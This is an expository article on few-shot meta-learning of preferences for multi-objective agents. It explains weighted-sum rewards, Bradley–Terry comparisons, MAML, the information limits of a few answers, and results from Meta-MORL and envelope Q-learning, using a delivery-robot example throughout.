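# Few-shot meta-learning of preferences: adapting an agent to a new trade-off between objectives from a handful of examples

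## Objectives, weights and learning to adapt

Few-shot meta-learning of preferences is a set of machine-learning methods for adapting an agent to a new person from very little information about what that person wants. The agent has several conflicting goals. Its developers first train it on many different balances between those goals so that it learns to find a new balance from a handful of examples. The methods grew out of research on simulated robots, and researchers now also use them to adapt language models to individual users.

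A delivery robot, for example, can drive fast, or it can save energy by accelerating gently and slowing well before corners, but it cannot fully do both. How much speed to give up to save energy depends on the operator, the person whose wishes the robot should follow. Suppose the last operator carried urgent parcels and cared about little but speed, while a new one has to get through a long shift on one battery charge. The robot can already steer and avoid people, and it can keep using those skills unchanged. It still has to learn how the new operator balances speed against energy saved, and the operator doesn't want to answer hundreds of questions about it.

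### Objectives and weights

An objective is one of the separate things that count towards an agent's score. Speed is one, energy saved another. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, each action earns a numerical reward, and with several objectives that reward becomes a list of numbers. Training has to improve the agent's policy, the rule that picks an action in each situation, and for that it needs a single number to maximise. The usual choice is the weighted sum:

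$$r = \sum_{i} w_i\, r_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward on objective $i$, and the weight $w_i$ sets how much that objective counts. A particular set of weights expresses a trade-off. Because the weights sum to one, the weight on speed determines the weight on energy, so a single number specifies the robot's trade-off. An agent with five objectives needs four such numbers. The effect of a weight also depends on the units of its reward. If an engineer multiplied the speed reward by ten and left the weights alone, the robot would favor speed much more strongly.

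A run that is slower than another and also uses more energy is worse under any weighting of speed and energy. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition of a Pareto-optimal policy as one for which no other policy does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of these policies, none of which can be improved on one objective without losing on another.

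A weighted sum cannot pick out every point on the front. Suppose the only three behaviours available score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two objectives. None beats another on both objectives, so all three lie on the front. But for any weights that add up to 1, the third has a weighted sum of 0.4, while the better of the other two gets at least 0.5. An operator who prefers the balanced behaviour therefore cannot obtain it by any setting of the weights. Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, call the reachable part of the front the convex coverage set and design their agent to cover only that part. Other formulas can reach more of the front, such as the Chebyshev function mentioned by Chen, Ghadirzadeh and colleagues (2018) in *Meta-Learning for Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, which scores a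 behaviour by its weighted distance from an ideal point.

### Comparisons and reward models

Few people could put a number on how much speed matters to them. It is easier to watch two deliveries and pick the better one. One such answer is a comparison, and learning from comparisons requires some link between scores and answers. The common link is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

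The left side is the probability that the person prefers A to B, and $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the two reward scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead for A gives about 73%, and a three-point lead gives about 95%. Even a clearly better option sometimes loses, so the model allows for slips and changes of mind. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it.

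When the score comes from a weighted sum, the difference in the exponent becomes $\sum_i w_i\,(r_i(A) - r_i(B))$, which is A's lead on each objective multiplied by that objective's weight, summed over objectives. A stated preference between A and B therefore carries information about the weights, even if the operator never stated them.

A reward model is a learned function that supplies the scores. Training makes the answers people gave as probable as possible by minimising the sum of $-\log P$ over all recorded comparisons. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a reward with several components in the same way, so each objective's scores are learned from the comparisons.

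Language models need this kind of help more than robots do, because no meter reads off how clear or how polite a response is. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, use a small shared set of base reward functions. Each base function $\phi_k(x, y)$ scores a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and one user's reward model is a mixture of them:

$$r_w(x, y) = \sum_{k} w_k\, \phi_k(x, y)$$

The base functions stand where speed and energy stood for the robot, with the difference that nobody names them in advance. Training finds them. (The gradient steps that fit these mixing weights do not by themselves keep them non-negative or make them sum to one, so they are weights in a slightly looser sense than the robot's.)

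### Meta-learning as two nested loops

A handful of comparisons is far too little data to train a neural network from scratch, because the network would fit those answers and mispredict the operator's choice on the next pair. Pooling the answers of all earlier operators does not solve the problem either. If two operators watched the same pair of deliveries and chose differently, a single reward model fitted to both answers would score the deliveries equally, which matches neither operator's preference.

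Natarajan and Tadepalli (2005), in *Dynamic Preferences in Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, considered an agent whose weights change over time. Their method stores a few policies, picks a suitable one whenever new weights arrive, and improves it from there. They reasoned that a few good policies may cover the infinitely many possible weights well. The method used tables of values, and Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, judged it infeasible for problems that require neural networks.

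Meta-learning reuses past experience differently, by treating each earlier operator as a complete practice task and training the system to learn such tasks well. The best-known version is model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), from *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017). It searches for one set of starting parameters from which a few ordinary training steps lead to a good result for any operator.

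MAML runs one loop inside another. The inner loop imitates the arrival of a single operator $i$. It starts from the shared parameters and takes a training step on a few of that operator's examples:

$$\theta'_i = \theta - \alpha\, \nabla_\theta\, L_i(\theta;\, S_i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the shared starting parameters, the numbers in the network that training can change. $S_i$ is the small set of examples from operator $i$, often called the support set. $L_i$ is the loss, a measure of how badly the network predicts those examples; with comparisons, it is the sum of $-\log P$ from above. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L_i$ points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, so subtracting it moves the parameters the opposite way, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The result, $\theta'_i$, is the set of parameters fitted to operator $i$. A few steps in a row work just as well as one.

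The outer loop then asks how good that fit was, on examples from the same operators that the inner loop never used, and changes the starting point accordingly:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta\, \nabla_\theta \sum_i L_i(\theta'_i;\, Q_i)$$

$Q_i$ holds the held-out examples of operator $i$, the sum runs over a batch of operators, and $\beta$ is the step size of the outer loop. Without the held-out examples, the procedure would favour starting points that let the network memorise its few examples.

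The detail that separates MAML from ordinary pretraining is easy to miss in the notation. The outer loop measures the loss at $\theta'_i$, after adaptation, but takes the gradient with respect to $\theta$, before adaptation. Pretraining would minimise the loss at $\theta$ itself and so look for the best compromise among all past operators. MAML accepts a starting point that serves nobody particularly well, provided that one step from it goes a long way in the right direction. The price is some extra computation, because the outer gradient has to pass back through the inner step, and by the chain rule that brings in second derivatives:

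$$\nabla_\theta L_i(\theta'_i; Q_i) = \left(I - \alpha \nabla^2_\theta L_i(\theta; S_i)\right) \nabla_{\theta'_i} L_i(\theta'_i; Q_i)$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. Finn and colleagues also describe a first-order version that keeps only the last factor, the gradient at the adapted parameters.

The outer loop, with its simulated arrivals, is the meta-training phase. It has ended by the time a real new operator arrives. In the second phase, adaptation, only the inner step runs, using that operator's own examples. Before the first example arrives, the system acts on the starting point alone, so the starting point serves as a prior, an assumption about the new operator that comes entirely from earlier ones.

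A year after MAML appeared, Chen and colleagues applied it to multi-objective agents. They treated each randomly drawn set of weights as a task, so that a single meta-learned policy replaced the store from 2005. *MIRACL* (2026), a method for planning supply chains, also starts from a meta-learned policy and fine-tunes it separately for each sampled set of weights.

*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) describes a trade-off common to all such methods. Adaptation needs less data, but meta-training needs much more, and the system may do worse on tasks unlike those in meta-training. It may therefore adapt poorly to an operator with unusual priorities.

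### Where the adaptation happens

In plain MAML, adaptation changes the network's parameters. This is the most flexible arrangement because the new operator's examples can alter anything the network does, and the same training steps can continue if there are more examples. The flexibility is also a danger, because a few examples cannot determine a network's thousands or billions of parameters. Cai and colleagues raise this objection to methods that train a separate set of parameters for each user from scratch.

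Another approach keeps the network fixed and infers only a short vector that the network takes as input. Yang and colleagues (2019) train one network with the weights as an extra input, so the trained network contains a policy for every trade-off. If the operator can state the weights, the agent uses them directly and needs no further learning. If not, the agent tries weights drawn from a bell-shaped distribution and shifts the distribution towards those that earn more reward. The search covers only a few numbers, however large the network is, but it can find only behaviours that the network has already learned.

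The mixture of base reward functions also belongs here, although it uses MAML's equations. In Cai and colleagues' method, the inner loop adapts only one user's mixing weights, starting from meta-learned weights $w_0$, and keeps the base functions fixed. The outer loop improves both $w_0$ and the base functions. Choosing what to adapt is therefore separate from choosing how to adapt it.

A network can also adapt without any change to its stored numbers if it receives the examples as input. Beck and colleagues describe an early design of this type called RL², a recurrent network, which has an internal memory that each new input updates. The network receives every state, action and reward in turn, and its memory carries over from one episode to the next, so its behaviour shifts as evidence builds up. The equivalent with a language model is to place a user's earlier choices in the text that the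 model reads before it judges a new response. Adapting this way takes very little computation, but the result depends on how the network learned to use such input during meta-training. Beck and colleagues warn that RL² can generalise poorly to tasks outside the range of its training. Cai and colleagues add, in arguing for their own approach, that a few examples in the input may not be enough to tell one user from another.

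### What "few" counts

The "shot" in "few-shot" comes from image recognition, where a one-shot learner gets one labelled picture of each new class. The count is per class, so a learner in a five-shot test with five classes gets 25 pictures. In work on agents and preferences, "shot" is used for three largely unrelated quantities.

Some papers count training updates, the steps by which an optimiser changes the parameters. Chen and colleagues call learning few-shot when a policy needs only a few more training iterations to suit new weights. Yang and colleagues (2026) apply the term to 1,000 gradient steps on recorded runs. An update takes computing time but may require nothing from the operator. In both papers, the network receives the weights or a reward built from them, so there is no unknown preference to discover.

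Other papers count episodes, which are complete runs in the environment. This is the usual measure in meta-reinforcement learning, where Beck and colleagues define fast adaptation as learning a task within a handful of episodes. Yang and colleagues (2019) let their agent search for hidden weights over 15 episodes in one game and 100 in another. The number of episodes per update varies. A single training update uses 20 episodes in Finn and colleagues' navigation task and 40 for a simulated four-legged robot learning which way to walk. With a real delivery robot, running 40 episodes before the first update might take most of a shift.

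The third quantity is the number of answers a person gives. In the work of Cai and colleagues, the scarce examples are comparisons in which one user indicates which of two responses they prefer. Of the three quantities, only answers directly require the operator's patience. The number of answers does not determine the number of updates, because the inner loop can take several steps on the same few comparisons. Collecting answers also need not involve new episodes, because the operator can judge recordings.

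The three also differ in how much information they give about the weights. A comparison between two options gives at most one bit. In the episodes of Yang and colleagues (2019), the agent receives numerical rewards that the hidden weights determine exactly, without human error or changes of mind. Fifteen such episodes therefore provide much more evidence about the weights than fifteen answers from a busy operator.

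## What a few answers can determine in theory

Suppose the delivery robot has four ways of running its route, and its engineers have scored each one on speed and on energy saved. Write $w$ for the weight on speed, so that energy saved gets $1-w$. Each weighted sum then depends on $w$ alone:

| Behaviour | Speed | Energy saved | Weighted sum | Has the highest sum when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | $2+6w$ | never |
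| B | 5 | 6 | $6-w$ | $w$ is below 0.5 |
| C | 9 | 1 | $1+8w$ | $w$ is above 0.6 |
| D | 7 | 4 | $4+3w$ | $w$ is between 0.5 and 0.6 |

The operator can't state $w$, so the robot can't simply look up the last column. But the operator is willing to watch recordings and say which run is better.

### Two answers that settle the choice

The robot shows A and B, and the operator prefers A. We assume for now that the operator always picks the run with the higher weighted sum. Then $2+6w > 6-w$, which gives $w > 4/7$, or about 0.571. Next the robot shows C and D, and the operator prefers D. That means $4+3w > 1+8w$, so $w < 0.6$.

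The weight now lies between 0.571 and 0.6, and D has the highest sum everywhere in that range, so the robot can stop asking questions. Further questions would narrow the range without changing how the robot drives, because the best behaviour changes only at 0.5 and 0.6.

No weighting selects behaviour A, which the operator has just preferred to B, even though A is on the Pareto front. A robot that alternated between C and D would average 8 for speed and 2.5 for energy saved, beating A on both, so at any weight at least one of C and D scores higher than A. A comes closest at $w = 0.6$, where it scores 0.2 less than each of them.

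### One wrong answer

Now let the true weight be 0.58. The four sums are 5.48 for A, 5.42 for B, 5.64 for C and 5.74 for D. A leads B by only 0.06, and at that gap the Bradley–Terry model gives a 51.5% chance that the operator picks A. A slip is almost as likely as a correct answer. (The figure depends on the scale of the scores. If the engineers multiplied them all by ten, it would rise to about 65%.)

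Suppose the operator picks B by mistake. The robot concludes that $w$ is between 0 and 0.571. The correct answer about C and D then adds nothing, because any weight below 0.571 is already below 0.6. If the robot acts on the midpoint, 0.286, it chooses B, which is 0.32 worse for this operator than D.

A third question, B against D, corrects the robot's choice. The operator picks D, so $w$ must exceed 0.5. The range shrinks to 0.5–0.571, its midpoint is 0.536, and the robot chooses D again. But the range still excludes the true weight of 0.58, and no later answer can restore it, because each answer only removes values. The robot drives correctly because D happens to be best on both sides of 0.571. Methods that allow for mistaken answers when they choose questions avoid this problem by making a weight less likely instead of ruling it out.

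### Weights that the questions never touch

Mistakes are not the only obstacle. Give the robot a third objective, clearance, which measures how far it stays from pedestrians, and suppose all four runs score 5 on it. With $w_s$, $w_e$ and $w_c$ as the weights on speed, energy and clearance, A's lead over B is

$$3w_s - 4w_e + 0 \cdot w_c$$

The last term is zero whatever $w_c$ is. The operator's preference for A therefore implies that $w_s/w_e$ exceeds 4/3, the preference for D over C implies that it is below 3/2, and neither answer constrains $w_c$. Both answers are consistent with weights of (0.58, 0.42, 0), but also with weights of (0.058, 0.042, 0.9), which describe an operator who cares about almost nothing but clearance.

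Suppose the robot finds a new behaviour, E, that scores (9, 5, 1) because it saves time and energy by cutting close to people. E ranks above D under the first set of weights (7.32 to 5.74) but below it under the second (1.63 to 5.07). Asking about more pairs from the original four would not show which set is right, even if the operator never made a mistake, so the robot would have to rely on its prior.

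Under the Bradley–Terry model, the operator's answers still carry a little information about $w_c$. A large weight on clearance shrinks the effect of every difference in speed and energy, so the operator answers questions about them less consistently. But a careless operator who gives clearance no weight would answer just as inconsistently, so the robot could use this information only if it already knew how careful the operator was.

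### Counting the information

*FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025), a method for personalising language models, treats $N$ comparisons as an $N$-bit description of a person. Such a description can distinguish at most $2^N$ cases, so ten error-free answers can distinguish up to 1,024.

The robot's questions fall well short of that ceiling. Two answers can combine in four ways, but no weight can produce one of them, B over A together with C over D, because it would have to be both below 0.571 and above 0.6. With a single weight to find, each question cuts the line from 0 to 1 at one point, so ten questions fixed in advance produce at most 11 ranges. To reach 1,024, the robot must choose each question after hearing the previous answer and halve the remaining range every time. It also needs a pair of behaviours for every cut it might make, and the six pairs formed by the four behaviours here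 cut the line at only five different points. Fixed questions can separate more regions when there are more objectives. With five objectives, ten fixed questions can separate up to 386.

Errors reduce the yield much further. If each answer is wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others, it carries at most

$$1 - H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. For $p = 0.2$ this comes to 0.278, so ten answers carry about 2.8 bits, enough to separate roughly seven equally likely cases. An operator with that error rate would have to answer about 36 questions to supply what a perfect one supplies in ten. Repeating a question helps a little. The majority of three answers is wrong about 10% of the time instead of 20%, but only if the errors are independent. An operator who misreads a recording will probably misread it the same way again.

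If answers are perfect, a system that chooses its own questions learns most efficiently by cutting the remaining range in half each time. But as the range narrows around the true weight, its questions compare runs the operator finds nearly equal, where mistakes are most common. Answers with the 48.5% error rate of the first question above would each provide less than a thousandth of a bit of information.

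### What earlier operators contribute

Three bits can distinguish at most eight candidates, and meta-learning gets those candidates from earlier operators. Theoretical work from 2020 quantifies how much this reduces the number of answers needed.

Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan (2020), in *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations*, study tasks in which the learner predicts a number from $d$ inputs. All tasks share $r$ features, each of them a fixed combination of the inputs, and a task differs from the others only in the $r$ coefficients it puts on those features. With $n_1$ examples from earlier tasks and $n_2$ from the new one, their method's prediction error on the new task is at most of the order of

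$$\frac{d\,r^2}{n_1} + \frac{r}{n_2}$$

Learning the new task alone would give $d/n_2$. With a thousand inputs and five shared features, the term that depends on the new task's data is 200 times smaller than that. *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably* (Du and Hu, 2020) obtains a similar rate. *On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (Tripuraneni and Jordan, 2020) extends the idea beyond linear models, showing that once the shared part is accurate, the data needed for a new task depend only on the complexity of the small part specific to that task. These formulas leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they can't be used to calculate how many questions to ask. The linear results also assume numerical outcomes, each of which usually carries more information than a comparison.

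The saving depends on the earlier tasks differing enough from one another. Tripuraneni and colleagues point out that if the coefficients of all earlier tasks have no component in one direction, the examples contain no information about the corresponding feature, so no method can recover it.

If every earlier operator of the robot had weights of (0.6, 0.4) on speed and energy, for example, one shared feature, 0.6 times speed plus 0.4 times energy, would explain all their answers. Adaptation could then only rescale that feature for a new operator, and no number of answers could change the ratio between its two weights. If another earlier operator had weights of (0.3, 0.7), the system would have two features to combine. It could then represent someone who cares only about speed by taking 7/3 of the first feature and subtracting 4/3 of the second.

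In practice, the two operators' weights must differ by more than a small amount. If the other operator's weights had been (0.58, 0.42), the same newcomer would need 21 times the first feature minus 20 times the second. This mixture is still exact in principle, but it multiplies any small error in the learned features about twentyfold.

### The user-diversity theorem

Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, brings the idea of diversity to language models that learn from people's choices. Each user's reward is a weighted mixture of shared learned features, much like the base reward functions of the previous section. In each round the system meets a random user with a prompt, offers some responses, sees which one the user picks, and refits the features and everyone's weights to all the choices so far. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

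- The set of users is finite, and the same users keep returning.
- Their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, or its extension to more than two options.
- The true features and weights belong to the family of models that the system searches. The family is closed and bounded, and rewards change continuously with its parameters.
- For almost every user and prompt, one response is best and beats the runner-up by at least a fixed margin. This has to hold for every model in the family, not only the true one.

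The diversity condition concerns rival models that put almost the correct weights on every user but have the wrong features, and would therefore recommend worse responses. Let $g$ be the difference between a rival's features and the true ones for a given response, and let $\lambda_i$ be the list of user $i$'s weights. The condition requires that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[g^\top G\, g\right], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}_i\left[\lambda_i \lambda_i^\top\right]$$

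stay above some positive number for all such rivals, however close their weights come to the true ones. In words, whenever wrong features would lead to worse recommendations, enough users must have weights that expose the error. It is sufficient that the users' weights, taken together, span every direction.

Kang proves that under this diversity condition, the total reward lost to wrong recommendations stays below a fixed limit, however long the system runs. Kang also proves that if the condition fails, the worst-case loss grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds for every learner that keeps its choice of responses within a fixed factor of a reference model's.

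The claim that diversity is necessary does not hold up. In the appendix, Kang proves that under the same assumptions, any model that recommends noticeably worse responses must also fit the users' choices noticeably worse. Kang also proves that this property is equivalent to the diversity condition. The condition therefore always holds under these assumptions, so the companion theorem never applies. Intuitively, if none of the users cares about a feature, a mistake about it never changes what is best for any of them.

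For the same reason, the theorem gives no guarantee for a new operator, who may care about the one feature that all earlier users ignored. The 2020 results are more relevant to that case, and they do require earlier people to differ from one another. Learning can also be very slow even with a fixed limit on losses. In Kang's simulation with ten users, the fastest of three runs made its last wrong recommendation after about 103,000 rounds, or roughly 10,000 choices per user.

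The number of earlier people matters separately from the number of answers each one gives. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, bound the gap between a reward model's error on its training data and its error across the whole population. For $m$ raters who give $n$ answers each, and for large $m$, the bound shrinks in proportion to

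$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}$$

where $V_{\text{within}}$ is how much the model's error varies from one answer to the next for a typical rater, and $V_{\text{between}}$ is how much its average error varies from rater to rater. More answers per rater reduce only the first term. With a fixed group of raters, the bound never reaches zero, since no quantity of answers from twenty people shows how the twenty-first differs from them.

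For a fixed total number of answers, the bound is lowest with one answer per rater. Meta-learning cannot use so few, because its two loops need several answers from each person. Barreto and colleagues also show that personalisation can be counterproductive. If everyone agrees, a model that distinguishes between people offers no benefit and may need more data than a shared one, because it has more possibilities to rule out.

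### Goals and mistakes

So far the operator's errors have been random, but people also err systematically, and then more answers may not help. For example, B is the right behaviour for an operator whose true weight on speed is 0.4. But this operator overrates speed by a factor of 2.1 relative to energy, because speed is easy to see in a recording and energy use is not. The ratio of the weights, 0.4 to 0.6, becomes 1.4 to 1. The operator then answers every question exactly as someone with a true weight of 0.583 would, so no comparison between runs can tell the two people apart. The robot infers 0.583 and chooses D.

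Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) give the general argument in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents the person's goals, and a planner $p$, which turns goals into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, $\pi = p(R)$. Their first theorem states that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores its reward function and always produces $\pi$. Even knowing how a person would act in every situation therefore does not rule out any goal.

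Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its reward function together, and find that some absurd explanations are among the shortest. In one, the person wants nothing and just behaves this way. In another, the person's only goal is to do exactly what they do. A third reverses the sensible explanation, so that the person has the opposite goals and always pursues them as badly as possible. It takes only two extra minus signs to describe, so it is about as simple as the sensible explanation.

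They also argue that the sensible explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to include the details of human bias, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate or wine. This is a conjecture supported by examples. The results also assume a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the true explanation was the shortest.

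Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding what they call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which observation alone cannot supply. People often agree when they judge one another's irrationality, and Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people already share such assumptions. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) accepts the impossibility result and looks for the weakest assumptions that avoid it. One is that people plan nearly optimally, which rules out the explanation that a person has the opposite goals and always does the worst thing for them.

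The robot's set-up already contains assumptions of this sort. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the operator is more likely to pick the better run, and requiring weights to be non-negative rules out opposite goals. An operator who always picked the worse run could not have given the two answers in the first example anyway, because preferring A to B would then require a weight below 0.571 and preferring D to C a weight above 0.6. But none of this rules out the operator who overrates speed. That requires outside knowledge, for instance that people watching recordings tend to misjudge energy use.

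If the system only has to predict which run the operator will pick, there is no need to choose between the two explanations, because their predictions are identical. The choice matters when the robot acts on the inferred weight to serve the operator's goals.

### What a weighted sum cannot express

The calculations above also assume that the operator's preferences can be written as a weighted sum. An operator might instead need an energy score of at least 2 to finish the shift and, beyond that, want to go as fast as possible. The best run for this operator is A, which would not be chosen under any weight. C is faster, but its energy score is too low.

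The operator's answers are consistent, but no weight fits them, because preferring A to C requires $w$ below 0.5 and preferring A to D requires $w$ above 0.667. The Bradley–Terry model treats this conflict as noise and, without any visible failure, finds the weight that makes the two answers most likely, which is about 0.77. At that weight the robot chooses C, the only behaviour that breaks the operator's one firm requirement. If the operator compared all six pairs, the fitted weight would fall to about 0.54 and the robot would choose D, which is acceptable but slower than A.

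Strict priorities cause a related problem. An operator may want the robot to put clearance first and let speed decide only between runs with equal clearance. A weighted sum instead always sets an exchange rate between the two. With weights of 0.9 on clearance and 0.058 on speed, one point of clearance is worth about 15.5 points of speed. If clearance comes in whole points and speed scores run from 1 to 10, this works as a strict priority, because no gain in speed can make up for a lost point of clearance. If clearance can vary by a tenth of a point, the robot will pass that much closer to people whenever doing so gains more than 1.55 points of speed. A larger weight on clearance makes such trades rarer, but as long as speed has any weight, a gain in speed can still outweigh a small enough loss of clearance.

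Other formulas can express these wishes. Yang and colleagues (2019) mention earlier methods that maximise the lowest score on any objective, or the number of objectives that pass a threshold, but say these methods do not work when the preference is unknown. A simpler fix keeps the weighted sum and adds an objective that scores 1 if the run meets the energy requirement and 0 if not. With weights of 0.4 on speed, 0.1 on energy and 0.5 on the new objective, A scores 3.9, C and D score 3.7, and B scores 3.1, so the robot now chooses A. But the engineers have to know the threshold in advance. Base reward functions learned from data could take on the same stepped shape without an engineer's help if enough of the earlier people had the same threshold.

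## Simulation studies where the agent is given the weights or sees its score

A simulator can give the agent exact weights, or it can score each run with weights that the agent doesn't see. No operator has to answer questions, so wrong answers can't affect the results. These experiments measure how fast an agent can change its behaviour to suit a new trade-off, but they can't test whether people's answers reveal their weights. Much of the evidence for fast adaptation in robots still comes from them, and researchers now use the same design for language models.

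### One starting policy for many trade-offs

Chen and colleagues published their method, Meta-MORL, in 2018. The name stands for meta-learning for multi-objective reinforcement learning. It runs MAML's two loops with a random set of weights in place of each operator. One round of meta-training has three steps:

1. The simulated robot follows the shared policy while the program records its situations, actions and rewards, with a separate reward for each objective.
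2. The program draws a set of weights, copies the shared policy and trains the copy for one iteration to raise the weighted sum. It then does the same for other weights. All the copies can learn from the same recorded runs, because new weights only change how the rewards add up.
3. Each adapted copy makes new runs. The program scores them with that copy's weights and uses them to update the shared policy. This is the first-order version of MAML.

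After meta-training, the program fine-tunes a separate policy for each set of weights, starting from the shared one.

Chen and colleagues tried this on five control tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to bring its tip to a target without using much energy. In LunarLander, a rocket has to land safely while burning little fuel. In the other three tasks, a half-cheetah, an ant and a humanoid with 17 movable joints have to move forward. Each of these three tasks has five objectives, including speed and energy use, which conflict directly. They compared the method with the radial algorithm, which trains every policy from random starting parameters. Each method produced 30 policies per task, each for a different set of weights.

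The main measure was the hypervolume. With two objectives, this is the area of all score pairs that at least one behaviour in the set matches or beats, measured from a fixed reference point. With zero as the reference point, the delivery robot's four runs in the previous section cover an area of 41, or 37 without run D. A large hypervolume means a wide choice of good behaviours, but it doesn't show how well any one operator does.

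| Task | Hypervolume compared with training from scratch | Iterations for meta-training | Iterations for 30 policies from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 28% lower | 60,000 | 30,000 |
| LunarLander | 7% higher | 60,000 | 30,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 8% higher | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| Ant | 21% higher | 75,000 | 60,000 |
| Humanoid | 9% higher (corrected) | 103,500 | 120,000 |

One of the published Humanoid values almost certainly has a misprinted exponent. The values are $9.61 \times 10^6$ for Meta-MORL and $8.78 \times 10^4$ for the radial algorithm, a difference of more than a hundredfold, but the accompanying text describes similar performance at first and then an improvement of almost 10%. If the exponents were the same, the difference would be 9.5%. The text also describes the radial algorithm as equal or slightly better on LunarLander, but the published values put it slightly behind.

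On Humanoid, a new trade-off took about 70 iterations of fine-tuning after meta-training, against 4,000 from scratch. This result justifies calling the method few-shot. But meta-training took 690 rounds, each using five times as much data as an ordinary iteration for each of 30 sets of weights, which is equivalent to 103,500 iterations. With fine-tuning, the total was 105,600, 12% fewer than the radial algorithm's 120,000. At these rates, Meta-MORL needs fewer iterations than the radial algorithm once there are at least 27 trade-offs. The 10% improvement took another 30,000 iterations, which pushed the total above the radial algorithm's, although the radial algorithm had stopped improving by then.

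Chen and colleagues show this calculation only for Humanoid, but the same formula gives the other meta-training figures in the table. On three of the five tasks, meta-training alone took more training than learning all 30 policies from scratch, so an engineer with a simple robot and a few dozen operators would have done better without meta-training.

Starting from a shared policy plausibly explains the gains on harder tasks. Suppose the weights mostly reward saving energy. A humanoid that starts from random parameters will probably learn to fall over and lie still, because any attempt to walk uses more energy. A humanoid that starts from the shared policy can already walk, so it can learn to walk using less energy. Chen and colleagues also counted how many policies met a minimum standard, such as staying upright, and how many beat their counterpart under the same weights. Meta-MORL did better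 on both measures, and its lead was larger on the harder tasks.

The few iterations are training updates that use the exact weights supplied by the simulator. If an operator stated the wrong weights, the robot would adapt to them just as quickly.

### One network that takes the weights as input

Meta-MORL needs more training for every new operator. Yang and colleagues (2019) avoid this by making the weights an input to a single network. Their method, envelope Q-learning, is a version of Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the total future reward of each possible action and picks the action with the highest estimate. In envelope Q-learning, the network produces a list of totals for each action, one for each objective. The list $Q(s, a, w)$ contains the totals the agent expects if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then acts according to the weights $w$. The agent chooses the action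 whose list has the highest weighted sum.

Training moves each estimate towards a target, which consists of the rewards just received, $r$, plus the estimate for the next situation, $s'$:

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', a^*, w^*), \qquad (a^*, w^*) = \arg\max_{a,\, w'}\; w \cdot Q(s', a, w')$$

The number $\gamma$ is slightly below one and makes later rewards count for less. The earlier method of Abels and colleagues searches only over actions and keeps the weights fixed at $w$. The envelope version also searches over $w'$, so it includes what the network has learned under other weights, and it scores every option using $w$.

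Suppose the delivery robot has found only behaviour A from the previous section while practising with a speed weight of 0.58, and has found D while practising with a weight of 0.52. At a weight of 0.58, D is worth 5.74 and A is worth 5.48, so the envelope update adopts D at once. The older update would keep building on A until the robot happened to find D again while practising with a weight of 0.58.

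Training also reuses every recorded step with many different weights, which works because the weights affect which action the agent chooses but not what the action does. Yang and colleagues prove that the exact form of the update converges to estimates whose weighted sum is correct for every set of weights. In practice, a neural network approximates the estimates, and the search covers only a sample of weights.

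Envelope Q-learning did well when the agent knew the weights. In one game, the agent walks down a tree with six levels of left and right turns and picks one of 64 fruits, which contain different amounts of six nutrients. Each fruit is the best choice for some weights. On a scale where 1 means the agent finds all the best choices and no others, envelope Q-learning reached 0.987, against 0.914 for the older update. Both methods did worse when the tree had seven levels and 128 fruits. In a version of Super Mario Bros. with five objectives, envelope Q-learning's average weighted score was about twice as high as the older update's (321 against 163), although results varied widely between the five training runs. In simulated restaurant bookings, where the agent had to balance success against brevity, the gain was smaller, from 2.38 to 2.65.

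### Finding hidden weights from the score

Yang and colleagues also tested their search for hidden weights, in which the agent feeds different weights into the fixed network and moves towards those that give higher scores. After each episode, the agent sees only its total score, which the simulator computes with the hidden weights.

For the delivery robot with a hidden speed weight of 0.58, inputs below 0.5 lead to run B and a score of 5.42, inputs between 0.5 and 0.6 lead to run D and 5.74, and higher inputs lead to run C and 5.64. The search should therefore end between 0.5 and 0.6. Every input in that range earns the same score, so the robot's estimate of the operator's weight could be off by up to 0.08 even though it drives correctly.

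The scores contain more information than this kind of search uses. If the robot knows that run B has 5 for speed and 6 for energy saved, and it receives a total of 5.42, then $6 - w = 5.42$, so $w$ is exactly 0.58. In the previous section, two error-free answers only narrowed the weight to between 0.571 and 0.6. With six objectives, five runs with sufficiently different results would determine all the weights. A human operator can't give scores this exact, and one who could would probably be able to state the weights directly.

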